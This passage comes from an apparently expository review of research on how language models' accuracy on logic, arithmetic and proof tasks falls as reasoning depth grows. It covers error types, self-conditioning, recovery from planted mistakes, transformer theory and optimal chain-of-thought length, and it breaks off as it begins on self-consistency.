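The researchers read R1's reasoning, and the errors they found fit the narrower account. They examined 20 problems with lookaheads of at least 300 for which R1 reported no path. In 15, it overlooked a stated link partway along the route. In 5, it missed a link leaving the start and so ignored a whole branch. It invented a link in only 2. In 20 other problems, for which R1 gave a wrong path, it invented a link in 16 and overlooked one partway along the route in 13, often doing both. After overlooking a link, R1 usually continued correctly along the wrong branch.

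### Where real proofs fall on this scale

Rameshkumar and colleagues compared these limits with real data. In a large knowledge graph derived from Wikidata, a lookahead of 100 is at the 99th percentile, so nearly all questions about how two entries are connected fall within the range that reasoning models handled.

Mathematical proofs are longer by this measure if lines of text are treated as analogous to lookahead. In NaturalProofs, a collection of published proofs, the median proof has 16 lines and the 75th percentile is 32, about where accuracy on the English problems collapses. Rameshkumar and colleagues draw this analogy because a mathematician can nearly always make endless irrelevant deductions and so follow a long wrong branch. But a line can contain several inferences or none, and mathematical knowledge helps a reader dismiss most wrong branches immediately, while the invented words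 in DeepRD offer no such help. The comparison therefore does not show that models fail on half of real proofs.

In a more direct test, the researchers changed one line in a proof, for instance by reversing an inequality, and asked models to find the error. Accuracy fell sharply for longer proofs. However, the models also reported errors in some unaltered proofs, and the researchers describe the source material as noisy.

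### When a benchmark hides the decline

A model may appear unaffected by depth because it has seen the problems before. In *DEDUCE*, Pandey, Dubey and colleagues (2025) tested for this using GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. They changed the numbers in 165 problems and recalculated every intermediate value. They then gave each of six models the first few correct steps and checked whether it correctly calculated the value one, two or more hops later.

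On the original problems, the models got every value right at every distance. On the altered ones, the share of correct values fell by 15–30% between one hop and five. Llama 3.3 70B started at about 85% and lost 20 points over the range tested, while Qwen2.5-Math-72B started at 92% and lost 17. Accuracy depended on how many steps the model had to complete unaided, and the number of steps the researchers supplied in advance made little difference.

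Pandey and colleagues conclude that memorisation had hidden the decline, but the way they selected problems weakens this inference. They started with 1,000 problems and kept only those for which every model's original solution passed a series of checks, including a correct final answer. The models were therefore almost certain to score perfectly on the originals, whether or not they had memorised them. The changes may also have made the problems harder. Some altered versions were absurd, including one with 97 days in a week, and calculation errors were more common than errors of logic.

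The decline is better supported than its explanation. Accuracy also fell on arithmetic problems that the researchers generated from scratch, which the models could not have memorised. The small Llama 3 8B lost much of its accuracy on these problems, and larger models lost less.

### Tests with little or no decline

Some models show almost no decline through depth 10 on simpler tasks. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, gave models expressions such as ((A XOR B) XOR C) XOR D, along with the truth value of each letter and a table defining the operator. They used nine operators, some with invented names, and 50 problems for each operator at each depth from 1 to 10. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 98–100% for every group of operators at every depth. GPT-4o scored 98–100% at depths 6 to 10.

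These chains are easier than their depth suggests. The expression gives the operations in order, so the model never has to find the next one. Some operators also allow a shortcut. A chain of ten ANDs is true only if all eleven values are true, which happens once in 2,048 random problems, so a model that always answers "False" is nearly always right. With XOR, true and false answers are equally likely, because changing any one value changes the answer. GPT-4o still scored at least 98% at each depth from 6 to 10 on ZENT, which is XOR under an invented name, so the shortcut does not explain its accuracy.

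GPT-4o did worse at depth 2, where its accuracy was between 69% and 82% depending on the group of operators. It often answered these problems without working through them. On XOR it gave a one-token answer every time and was right 62% of the time. On the operator TARN, it used about 5 tokens at depth 2 and was 36% accurate, while at depth 3 it used 321 tokens and was 98% accurate. A model can therefore score better on a deeper problem if the problem prompts it to write out its steps.

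Some models were less accurate at certain depths. Llama 3.1 70B fell to 66% at depth 9 on the four operators with both new names and less familiar rules, but stayed at 92% on ZENT. Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors in 450 problems at depth 7 and almost none at depth 10. In all 31, every written step was correct, but the final answer contradicted the last step. Answer accuracy therefore understated the quality of the model's reasoning in this case, although it usually overstates it.

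Rao and colleagues also showed that a token limit can create a false decline in accuracy. With responses capped at 256 tokens, accuracy on some conditions appeared to fall by 30 to 54 points because the cap cut off the models' working.

GPT-5 did equally well on a task that does require finding the right rules. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M and colleagues, 2025) tested models on rules such as "kind and generous implies helpful", with 300 problems at each depth from 0 to 11. GPT-5 answered all 3,600 correctly, and did so again on a second set that replaced the adjectives with strings of random characters. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% with words but only 65% with random strings, and GPT-4.1 scored about 65% on both. The researchers counted unreadable responses as "not provable", so some of the errors may be formatting errors. GPT-5 was also much slower, taking about 90 hours per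 test set, compared with half an hour for GPT-4.1.

These results are consistent with ProLong, where GPT-5.5 also remained accurate at depth 10. They show that a depth of 10 does not by itself make a strong model inaccurate.

Strong models can also write valid proofs at moderate depth. Wu and colleagues asked models for as many different proofs as possible of each of 900 conclusions, at an average depth of 6, and checked the steps with an automated theorem prover. Gemini 3 Pro produced at least one valid proof for 96% of the problems, and 90% of its proofs were valid. Across the models tested, both measures fell as depth increased. The prover relies on a language model to translate each step into logic, but its results on whole proofs matched human experts' judgments in about 95% of cases.

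### Why depths from different tests are not comparable

GPT-4o's near-perfect score on ten Boolean operations is weak evidence of how well it does on other ten-step tasks. In *CRiT-QA* (2026), which asks questions about passages of text, the model's F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 53 at two hops to 37 at four. Each extra hop also adds another misleading chain of evidence, so the decline reflects both longer reasoning and more distraction.

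One unit of depth means something different in each test, and other demands grow along with it.

| Test | One unit of depth | What else grows | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProLong | One level of a proof tree | Number of rules and length of text | 50% |
| DeepRD, links | One round of search | Length of the list | About 0% |
| DeepRD, English | One round of search | Length of the list | 50% with 2 branches, 6% with 16 |
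| Altered GSM8K | One intermediate value | Amount of arithmetic | About 0% |
| Boolean chains | One operation, given in order | One more value to read | About 50%, but varies by operator |
| *CRiT-QA* | One hop between pieces of evidence | Number of misleading chains | About 0% |

Even within a single format, a problem may not require its stated number of steps. Juran and colleagues examined ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid from clues. Of the cells that straightforward deduction could fill, 71% had no step that every solution must include. These cells can still be hard, because every route to them may be long, but no single depth describes their difficulty.

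Wording can affect accuracy even when the structure is identical. Juran and colleagues confirmed that two versions of a block-stacking task, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, have plans of the same length with the same required actions, and differ only in the names used. Models that predate OpenAI's o1, its first reasoning model, reportedly scored up to 63% on the ordinary version but under 5% on the renamed one. Depth curves are therefore most useful for comparing models on the same test, or the same model at different depths of that test.

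### Evidence on newer models

No one appears to have published a curve of accuracy against proof depth for any model newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The closest results are from Qin and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash on document questions, but those questions are much shallower than the ones in ProLong.

*AbductionBench* (2026), which tests inference to the best explanation, plots the accuracy of the same two models against the number of steps they wrote. On short inputs, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell from 78.5% with two written steps to 53.1% with eight, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 74.2% with six to 47.9% with twelve. Models tend to write more when a problem is harder, so the extra steps may be a sign of difficulty instead of its cause, and these results don't measure how accuracy changes with depth.

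## Why models fail on long proofs

A model can fail on the goggles proof in three ways:

- It can take a useless step. From "Rosa is a trainee", the model deduces that she has a mentor, and then that she files a weekly report. Both deductions are valid, but no rule leads from there to goggles.
- It can make an execution error. The model picks the right rule, "every trainee is a staff member", but writes "Rosa is a visitor".
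- It can carry a mistake forward. Having written that Rosa is a visitor, the model applies rule 7 and concludes that she signs the register. The rule is real and the model applies it correctly, but to something false.

Useless steps and execution errors both lower step accuracy. Carrying a mistake forward does not lower it, because the proof has already gone wrong by then, but a model that stops building on its mistake can still reach the right answer.

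### Choosing a useless step

The most detailed evidence on useless steps comes from Saparov and He, who checked InstructGPT's proofs one step at a time. They could automate this because a small grammar generates every sentence in PrOntoQA. A parser runs the grammar backwards and turns "Every trainee is a staff member" into the formula ∀*x* (trainee(*x*) → staff(*x*)), meaning that anything that is a trainee is also a staff member. A program then tests whether each formula follows from the problem and the model's earlier conclusions, and compares it with the reference proof. Applied to the goggles problem, the labels would look like this:

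| What the model writes after "Rosa is a trainee" | Label |
|---|---|
| "Rosa is a staff member" | Canonical: valid, a single hop, and part of the reference proof |
| "Rosa has a badge" | Valid, but skips a hop |
| "Every trainee has a badge" | Valid only if the solver may merge two rules |
| "Rosa has a mentor" | Valid but misleading |
| "Rosa is a visitor" | Invalid |

On five-hop problems with invented category names, 93.2% of InstructGPT's steps were valid by the strictest standard and 5.9% were invalid. Yet when the problem listed its rules in the reverse of the order the proof needed, only 54.5% of the five-hop proofs were correct, even by the most permissive standard.

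Saparov and He located the first non-canonical step in each incorrect proof. This step was misleading far more often than it was invalid. Larger models were less likely to go wrong first with an invalid step or a skipped hop, so misleading steps were the main source of error in the largest model.

One of their examples contains all three failures. The problem states that Alex is a zumpus and asks whether Alex is hot. InstructGPT correctly worked through four hops to "Alex is a dumpus". The problem says that no dumpus is hot, so one more hop would have finished the proof. Instead, the model used another valid rule, that dumpuses are vumpuses, and from there reached "Alex is a numpus", where no rule applied. It then invented a rule, "Numpuses are jompuses", and correctly applied three real rules to the result. These took it back to its starting point, "Alex is a zumpus", and then to "Alex is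 feisty", after which it answered "True".

InstructGPT sometimes recovered from a misleading step, but the longer it stayed off the right path, the less likely it was to return. Saparov and He tried to teach it to recover by putting examples of depth-first search in the prompt, where the written reasoning follows a wrong branch, backtracks and tries another. The model got 55% of proofs right, compared with 54.5% before. The test used only 100 problems, so it could have missed a gain of several points, but it rules out a large one.

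These results come from a 2022 model tested on proofs of at most five hops, all using one kind of inference. The model also did better when the proofs used real categories and true rules. With these, its accuracy did not fall between three hops and five, apparently because it could use facts from its training about cats and mammals.

Later evidence on useless steps is less direct. Rameshkumar and colleagues showed that reasoning models can handle much more search than InstructGPT could, but still fail when the lookahead is large enough. The errors they found in R1's reasoning were mostly overlooked or invented links, not poor choices between links the model had seen. Strong models also fail at large depths in ProLong, where the solver never has to choose between routes, so useless steps cannot fully explain current models' failures. It is unclear whether they are still the most common first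 error, because finding out would take a step-by-step analysis like Saparov and He's.

The finding that individual steps are mostly valid also depends on the steps being easy. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) found that most failures in mathematical proofs by advanced reasoning models were logical violations, hidden assumptions, vague arguments or incomplete proofs. Logical violations and vague arguments are faults within single steps, which a hop in PrOntoQA gives a model much less opportunity to make.

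### Carrying out a step wrongly

To measure execution errors alone, Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which the model only has to carry out steps. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. The words act as the plan, and the dictionary contains all the necessary facts.

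All but the two smallest models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when Qwen3-32B, the best of them, answered without writing any reasoning, it had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Under the geometric law, its average step accuracy was therefore no more than about 95.5%, well below its accuracy on the first turn. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, even though the task requires no more knowledge or planning ability than a small model has.

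Models remained almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two given numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers but had to keep a running total, and fastest when they had to look up the numbers as well. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of the total while also looking things up. A long proof is similar, since the model must find the next rule while remembering what it has already established.

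However, models can sometimes keep track of a value over many steps. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave the smaller Qwen3-8B a 400-step bookkeeping task in which one part of each answer was a counter that went up by one. Over 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, the model never got the counter wrong. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each step, the model got the counter wrong in all 20 runs, while its accuracy on the rest of the current record changed little. Continuing a simple count may need only pattern-matching, so the perfect score is weak evidence about harder updates. But the errors after the insertions show that surrounding text can disrupt a value the model has to carry forward, even when it barely affects the rest of the current step.

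#### How earlier errors cause new ones

In the running-sum task, models became less accurate on later turns. Sinha and colleagues tested whether this was because the text was getting longer or because the models' own mistakes were accumulating in it. They replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share of these were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100.

Both explanations were partly right. The smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1 even when every earlier answer was correct, which suggests that the length of the text itself lowers accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong earlier answers increased, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

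In self-conditioning, seeing its old errors makes a model commit new ones. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Carrying a mistake forward therefore didn't lower accuracy, so the fall came from new errors. A likely reason is that language models learn to produce plausible continuations, and after many wrong answers, another wrong answer is plausible.

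Even the larger models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, became less accurate as the researchers put more errors into the history. With a fully correct history, they were nearly perfect on turn 100, so they had largely overcome the effect of length.

Thinking did solve the problem. In thinking mode, a Qwen3 model uses its reinforcement learning training to write a long chain of reasoning before each answer. Its accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The training rewards success, which may weaken the model's tendency to continue whatever pattern is in the text. The system also deletes the reasoning from previous turns, and the models' new reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. The experiment does not show which reason matters more. If it is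 mainly the second, the benefit may not extend to a mistake within a single chain of thought, because the earlier text remains in the context.

The researchers also tried several remedies that need no special training:

- Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not stop self-conditioning in the Gemma 3 models. This test is less certain, because the researchers had to generate artificial reasoning to go with the artificial answers.
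- Telling the model to recheck its total on every turn helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text filled its context window sooner. Qwen3 in thinking mode gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.
- Showing the model only its most recent turns improved accuracy. This works because the latest total contains everything the model needs. In the unbranched goggles proof, the latest conclusion is similarly all that matters. If rule 3 also required safety training, however, the model would need to remember a conclusion from another branch.

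#### How many steps fit in one answer

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and searched for the largest number that they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six. Reasoning models from 2025 did far better, but differed widely:

| Model | Steps in one answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
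| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If GPT-5 never corrected itself on the running-sum task, its 80% accuracy over 2,176 steps would imply about one error per 10,000 steps. GPT-5.5's score on ProLong at depth 20, where a proof has about 1,820 rule applications, implies six per 10,000. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that the number of steps alone does not explain the failures on ProLong. The running-sum prompt names each item in order, whereas in a ProLong problem at depth 20 the model has to find each rule or fact it needs among thousands.

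A list of numbers can also be added in any grouping, so this test does not strictly require models to work one step at a time. The researchers therefore repeated it with multiplying chains of 2×2 matrices, which is harder to do in parallel. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but with it models again managed many more steps.

### Continuing correctly from a mistake

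*Faith and Fate* gave an early account of how mistakes spread. The researchers studied multiplication, logic grid puzzles and an optimisation problem about choosing numbers from a list. They drew each solution as a graph in which every intermediate value is a node, with arrows from the values used to calculate it. They then compared the model's written working with the correct graph and put each value into one of four groups:

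- A fully correct value comes from correct inputs and correct calculations all the way back.
- A local error is a wrong calculation from correct inputs.
- A propagation error is a correct calculation from at least one wrong input.
- A restoration error is a correct value that comes from a wrong calculation.

A local error corresponds to an execution error in a proof, and a propagation error corresponds to a mistake carried forward. GPT-4 with worked examples and a version of GPT-3 trained on the tasks both got almost every value near the start of the graph fully correct. The share of fully correct values fell towards zero in deeper layers, and propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. The researchers took this as a sign that the models could perform single steps but could not plan and combine them.

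A constant error rate at each step can also produce this pattern, without a separate failure to combine steps. Suppose a model gets each step of a chain right with probability 0.95 and never recovers from a mistake. At step 20, 36% of values are fully correct, 2% are local errors and 59% are propagation errors. The remaining 3% come from a wrong calculation on a wrong input. Propagation errors are the most common because a single local error affects every later step.

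Restoration errors were common in the puzzles and the optimisation problem. When models multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, 82.3% of their correct answers had at least one error in the working. The researchers suspected that the models had memorised some of the answers. Memorised answers raise accuracy even when the model has not corrected its reasoning.

#### Planting a mistake

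More recent experiments insert a mistake into the reasoning to test whether the model builds on it. Serval did this with the counter, adding 10 to its value at about step 100. In all 20 runs, Qwen3-8B kept counting from the wrong number. When each later message included a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. The model could use the correct value when it was given, but did not work it out without the reminder.

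In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a school mathematics problem, with one calculation altered. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and gives away half. The altered solution gives 42 + 14 as 54. GPT-4o mini halved 54 correctly and answered 27 instead of 28. In another problem, Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the planted mistake, called it a typo and recalculated.

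| Model | Accuracy with correct beginning | Accuracy with planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

Larger models were usually much better at recovering, but these problems are short and easy for them. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that recovery depends heavily on a problem's difficulty. They changed one step in a solution that the model had got right, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. When they changed a number in the solution to a school mathematics problem, the small model Gemma 2 9B got a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time, compared with 64.5% on harder arithmetic problems with several steps.

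Planted mistakes also led to wrong answers more often when more steps remained. Across all the tasks, the rate was 19.7% with one or two steps left and 41.0% with nine or more. Some of this difference reflects the difficulty of the longer problems, but it also suggests that recovery may be least likely on long, hard proofs, where models are most likely to make mistakes. If so, the plateau in Miranda's two-state model is too optimistic at large depths.

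Reasoning models recover from wrong steps more often. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps into the reasoning of nine open-weight models, on problems that included 326 logic questions, and sampled eight continuations each time. For most models, the majority of continuations almost always reached the right answer, although mistakes early in the chain did more damage. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy after up to five wrong steps with some reasoning between them.

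The models often responded to a planted mistake by expressing doubt, such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right." Doubt seems to help, but prompting for it has little effect on this kind of error. When the researchers added "Wait" after a wrong step in the logic questions, the share of problems on which most continuations were right rose by less than one percentage point. The models usually recovered without it, so there was little room for improvement. Recovery made most models' reasoning about 10–30% longer.

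These high recovery rates may not apply to a model's own mistakes. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all the models had solved, and another model wrote the wrong steps. A model that can solve a problem has a good chance of spotting another model's error in it. But if a model makes a mistake because it misread a rule, it may misread the rule again when it checks.

### What each prompting method could repair

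The prompting methods introduced earlier act on different failures. The table gives what each could do in principle.

| Method | Useless steps | Execution errors | Mistakes carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | Little direct help, since the model still follows one route | Makes each step smaller | Helps only if the model notices the mistake as it writes |
| Self-consistency | Outvotes wrong routes if most samples take the right one | Outvotes errors that differ between samples | Leaves the faulty chain as it is, but can outvote it |
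| Tree-of-thought | Keeps other routes open | Can discard a wrong step if the scoring detects it | Can go back to before the mistake if the scoring detects it |
| Planning-based prompting | Chooses a route before the deductions begin | Little direct help | Little direct help, and a bad plan is itself a mistake that later steps follow |

Voting fails if the model prefers the wrong branch, because more samples then make the wrong answer more likely to win. Tree-of-thought relies on a model to score the proposed steps, and that model may miss the same errors as the one that proposed them. Better planning could still leave many errors in carrying out the plan. In the running-sum task, the models had a perfect plan from the start, but without thinking, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models usually made a mistake within 15 turns.

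## Chain-of-thought prompting

A chain-of-thought prompt can show worked examples with written steps, or add an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". Li, Liu and colleagues note in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that worked examples help even when their steps are wrong. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from the model writing steps, regardless of what the examples teach.

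### What a written step changes

A language model produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, usually dozens. Each layer can use results only from the layers below it, so layer 10 cannot use a result from layer 30. To answer the goggles question directly, the model has to get from "trainee" to "must wear goggles" within those layers. If it writes "Rosa is a staff member" first, that sentence becomes part of the input, and the model can use all its layers for the next hop.

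A model could merge pairs of rules in parallel instead of handling one hop per layer. Each round halves the length of the chain, so about ten rounds would cover 1,000 hops. But the model has to learn this procedure in training, and its number of layers stays the same however long the proof is.

### What a transformer can compute with written steps

Several theorems make this precise for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They concern which problems a transformer could solve at every input size, given ideal weights. Without written steps, it can solve only problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>. These are the problems that logic circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however large the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input's size.

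*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how what a transformer can compute from an input of *n* tokens changes with the number of steps it writes.

| Written steps | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| About log *n* | Little or nothing new |
| About *n* | Simulating any machine with a fixed number of states |
| About *n*<sup>2</sup> | Deciding whether a path connects two points in a network |
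| Any fixed power of *n* | Every problem an ordinary computer can solve in a time that is some power of *n*, and no others |

The third row covers the goggles problem. Each rule in the problem has one condition, so solving it means determining whether a path leads from "trainee" to "must wear goggles". If rule 3 also required safety training, the problem would belong to a harder family, in which rules can have several conditions. The last row covers that family. Merrill and Sabharwal show that, if some standard but unproven conjectures hold, no transformer can solve problems of every size in either family without written steps.

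Feng and colleagues reached a similar result in 2023 for arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, both modulo a fixed prime. According to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), they also identified a class of dynamic-programming algorithms that transformers can carry out with written steps. These algorithms build a solution from stored answers to smaller problems.

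Li and colleagues proved that *T* written steps are enough to evaluate any logic circuit with *T* gates. If each rule application in a proof counts as a gate, the number of steps that is enough depends on the total number of rule applications, not on proof depth. They also trained small transformers on four tasks, three of which, including circuit evaluation, probably have to be done in sequence. On those three, models needed only a few layers when they wrote out steps, but needed many layers or failed when they didn't.

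These theorems show what is possible, not what a trained model does. The proofs use hand-chosen weights and often simplify how attention works, and Merrill and Sabharwal say their results do not show that models learn to use the steps. The limits on direct answering concern problems whose size can grow without limit, so they do not rule out a direct answer to a four-hop problem or give the depth at which a particular model will start to fail.

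Other theorems show that models can learn to reason from written steps, but Xiao and Liu point out that these apply only to problems no longer than those in training. The theorems about what models can do in principle also assume that the model carries out every step perfectly.

### Why a longer chain can be less accurate

Writing smaller steps makes each one easier, but it also means more steps that can go wrong and more text to keep track of. Suppose a proof has 16 hops. Each written step has a 1% chance of an error in deciding what to do next. Working out several hops within one step also fails with a probability of 0.2% times the square of the number of hops. If the model never corrects itself, its accuracy depends on how it divides the work:

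| Written steps | Hops per step | Chance of an error-free run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 48% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% |
| 4 | 4 | 84% |
| 8 | 2 | 87% |
| 16 | 1 | 82% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, developed a theory of this trade-off. A task has *T* operations, which the model divides equally among *N* steps. The simplest version of their formula is

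*A*(*N*) = *α* × [(1 − *T*/*C*) × (1 − *T*/(*NM*))]<sup>*N*</sup>.

*A* is accuracy and *α* is a constant. The first bracket is the chance of setting up the next step correctly, which falls as the whole task gets larger. *C* is the largest task the model has trained for. The second bracket is the chance of carrying out the step correctly. *M* is the number of operations at which a single step is certain to fail, so a stronger model has a larger *M*. As the number of steps *N* increases, accuracy first rises and then falls. The best number of steps is higher for larger tasks and lower for stronger models.

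Like the geometric law, the formula assumes that errors are independent and that every step must be right, and it has no separate term for backtracking. It also assumes that a step's error rate is proportional to its size, so dividing the work into more steps gains little. If *α* is at most 1, accuracy cannot exceed *e*<sup>−*T*/*M*</sup> for any number of steps. When *T* is half of *M*, accuracy is at most 50% with one step and at most 61% with any number of steps. Larger gains are possible only if a step's error rate grows faster than its size, as in the 16-hop example. Wu and colleagues also give a more general version of the formula that allows this.

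The paper's clearest evidence comes from small models trained to add lists of numbers. On problems with 24 additions, one model was 96% accurate with 5 reasoning steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, the model came to use 5 steps most often.

The researchers also tested existing language models, giving Qwen2.5 models 30 hard competition problems and sampling 60 solutions of varying length to each. Solutions were most accurate at 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and at 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter model. The largest model's accuracy was up to 40 percentage points higher at the best length than at the longest. That gap is probably an overestimate, because the researchers picked the best length after seeing the results, with few solutions at each length. A solution can also be long because the model was already having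 difficulty with the problem.

Other studies find a best length for the chain of thought. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports one across ten tasks that require logic or tracking a changing state. In *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025), the best length increased with difficulty for three small Qwen2.5 models.

By contrast, *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that asking models for shorter reasoning lowered their accuracy, and that each question seemed to need a minimum number of tokens. This is compatible with the other studies' findings if the shortened reasoning was too short and the longest solutions in those studies were too long.

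#### Choosing among many answers

In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) use a different argument to derive a best chain length. They treat an answer as a choice among *m* options and argue that the error rate grows in proportion to *m*<sup>2/*d*</sup>, where *d* is roughly the number of independent ways inputs vary. Splitting one large choice into several small ones can therefore reduce error.

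When *d* = 2, the error is proportional to the number of options, so answering a question with 81 possible answers directly gives an error of 81 units. Splitting the answer into two choices among nine options each gives 9 + 9 = 18 units, and four choices among three options each give 12. A model can also take more steps than it needs, with several routes leading to the same answer. The error is then about 14 units with eight steps and 21 with sixteen. For *N* possible answers, the error is lowest with (2/*d*) ln *N* steps, or about 4.4 in this example.

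The theory assumes that the model can tell which next steps are plausible and errs only in choosing among them. It also adds up the errors from every step without accounting for the model correcting earlier ones. Nadgir and colleagues tested the theory on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3. Error was usually lowest at an intermediate length, but the hardest group of problems had no clear best length. They say the results are not definitive.

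This account does not explain why direct answers would become less accurate as proofs get deeper, because a true-or-false question has two possible answers however many hops the proof takes. The account fits better when the model must produce one of many possible answers, such as a path through a network.

### "Boule or Baguette?"

In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) made the largest comparison of direct answers and written proofs. They generated more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, which combines simple claims using "and", "or" and "if … then". A statement counts as true if it holds no matter which of its simple claims are true. Each statement comes with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A search program wrote the proofs and included its failed attempts. For a false statement, the text shows the program trying every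 option without success.

Tong and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of each model, one to answer immediately and the other to write the whole proof first. They trained both on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs. Both versions were highly accurate within the trained lengths.

The statements came in four sets. Two are mostly shallow and broad, meaning they contain many different statements of a given size. The other two are narrow, and the pigeonhole set is by far the deepest. Depth here means the number of distinct stages the search passes through, including wrong turns, so it differs from proof depth. In the paper's title, a round loaf stands for the broad sets and a long loaf for the narrow ones. The table shows average accuracy on the longer proofs for the largest Qwen2.5-Coder model tested on each set.

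| Set of statements | Direct answer | Proof first | Proof first, no answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: all connectives | 79% | 88% | 2% |
| Broad: only "if … then" | 35% | 76% | 2% |
| Narrow: is an item in a list? | 100% | 97% | 3% |
| Narrow and deep: pigeonhole problems | 83% | 37% | 49% |

Writing a proof raised accuracy on the broad problem sets and lowered it on the narrow ones. The largest drop was about 50 points, on pigeonhole problems, which ask whether some pigeons must share a hole. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models showed the same pattern.

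Much of that loss came from tests the model didn't finish. In 49% of the pigeonhole tests, it reached its 32,000-token limit without giving an answer, which counted as wrong. When it did answer, it was right about 72% of the time, still 11 points below the direct version. The unfinished problems may have been harder than the rest, so this comparison probably favors the written proofs.

The mix of true and false statements also affects the scores. In the "if … then" set, 99% of the training statements were true but 86% of the test statements were false, and the direct model answered "true" too often. When true and false statements are weighted equally, the advantage of writing a proof on this set shrinks from 42 points to between 8 and 11, but the better version on each of the four sets stays the same.

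The narrow sets may also be easier to answer directly than their long proofs suggest. A model can check whether an item is in a list by comparing it with every entry at once, while the written proof goes through the entries in sequence. The 51,000 pigeonhole statements come from only 36 problems with the brackets moved around, which changes the search but not the answer. If the same problems appear in both training and testing, a direct model could remember the answers. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of depth and breadth from those of wording, text length and the search procedure.

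They tested whether the benefit on the broad sets came only from seeing proofs in training. They took a model that had learned to write proofs and trained one copy to answer directly and another to keep writing proofs. On the set with all connectives, median accuracy was 69% for direct answers and 82% for written proofs, so writing the proof at test time helped in itself.

A correct answer often followed an incorrect proof. Tong and colleagues used Lean to check 100 outputs per set from a model with 7 billion parameters. On the "if … then" set, 59% of the outputs had the right answer, but only 23% had both the right answer and steps that Lean accepted throughout. On pigeonhole problems, the model called 15 statements true but gave no valid proof for any of them.

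To explain why long proofs can hurt accuracy, Tong and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that judges whether two symbols belong to the same chain. One version answers directly, and the other first lists every symbol in a chain. Because the model gives all tokens about equal weight, the one that matters has less influence as the list grows. To handle chains twice as long, the model must be about twice as wide if it answers directly, but about four times as wide if it writes the list. They do not claim that this explains the pigeonhole results, since failure to finish was a major cause of those.

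The models learned to copy one fixed search procedure written in formal code, so none of these results measures chain-of-thought prompting. A prompted model generates its own steps and can skip a dead end that the search program would explore in full. Many reasoning models also learn through reinforcement learning, which can reward correct final answers. The experiment shows that imitating long proofs can fail on proofs longer than those in training, but not that asking a model to reason makes it worse at deep problems.

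In *When Reasoning Collapses*, a two-page student abstract, Ikramullah, Majeed and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5 scored 90% on depth-4 ProofWriter problems when it answered directly and 0% when asked to reason. These figures are not reliable. The test had only 100 problems across five depths, and two of the other four models scored 0% with both prompts. Guessing should score higher than that, so the scoring program probably failed to read many of the answers. In Roy and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 answered every problem correctly up to depth 11.

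## Self-consistency and voting at each step

A chain of thought is a single attempt at a proof, so one unlucky mistake can spoil the answer. Self-consistency makes many attempts and keeps the answer that most of them reach. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method, which has three steps:

1. Give the model an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt.
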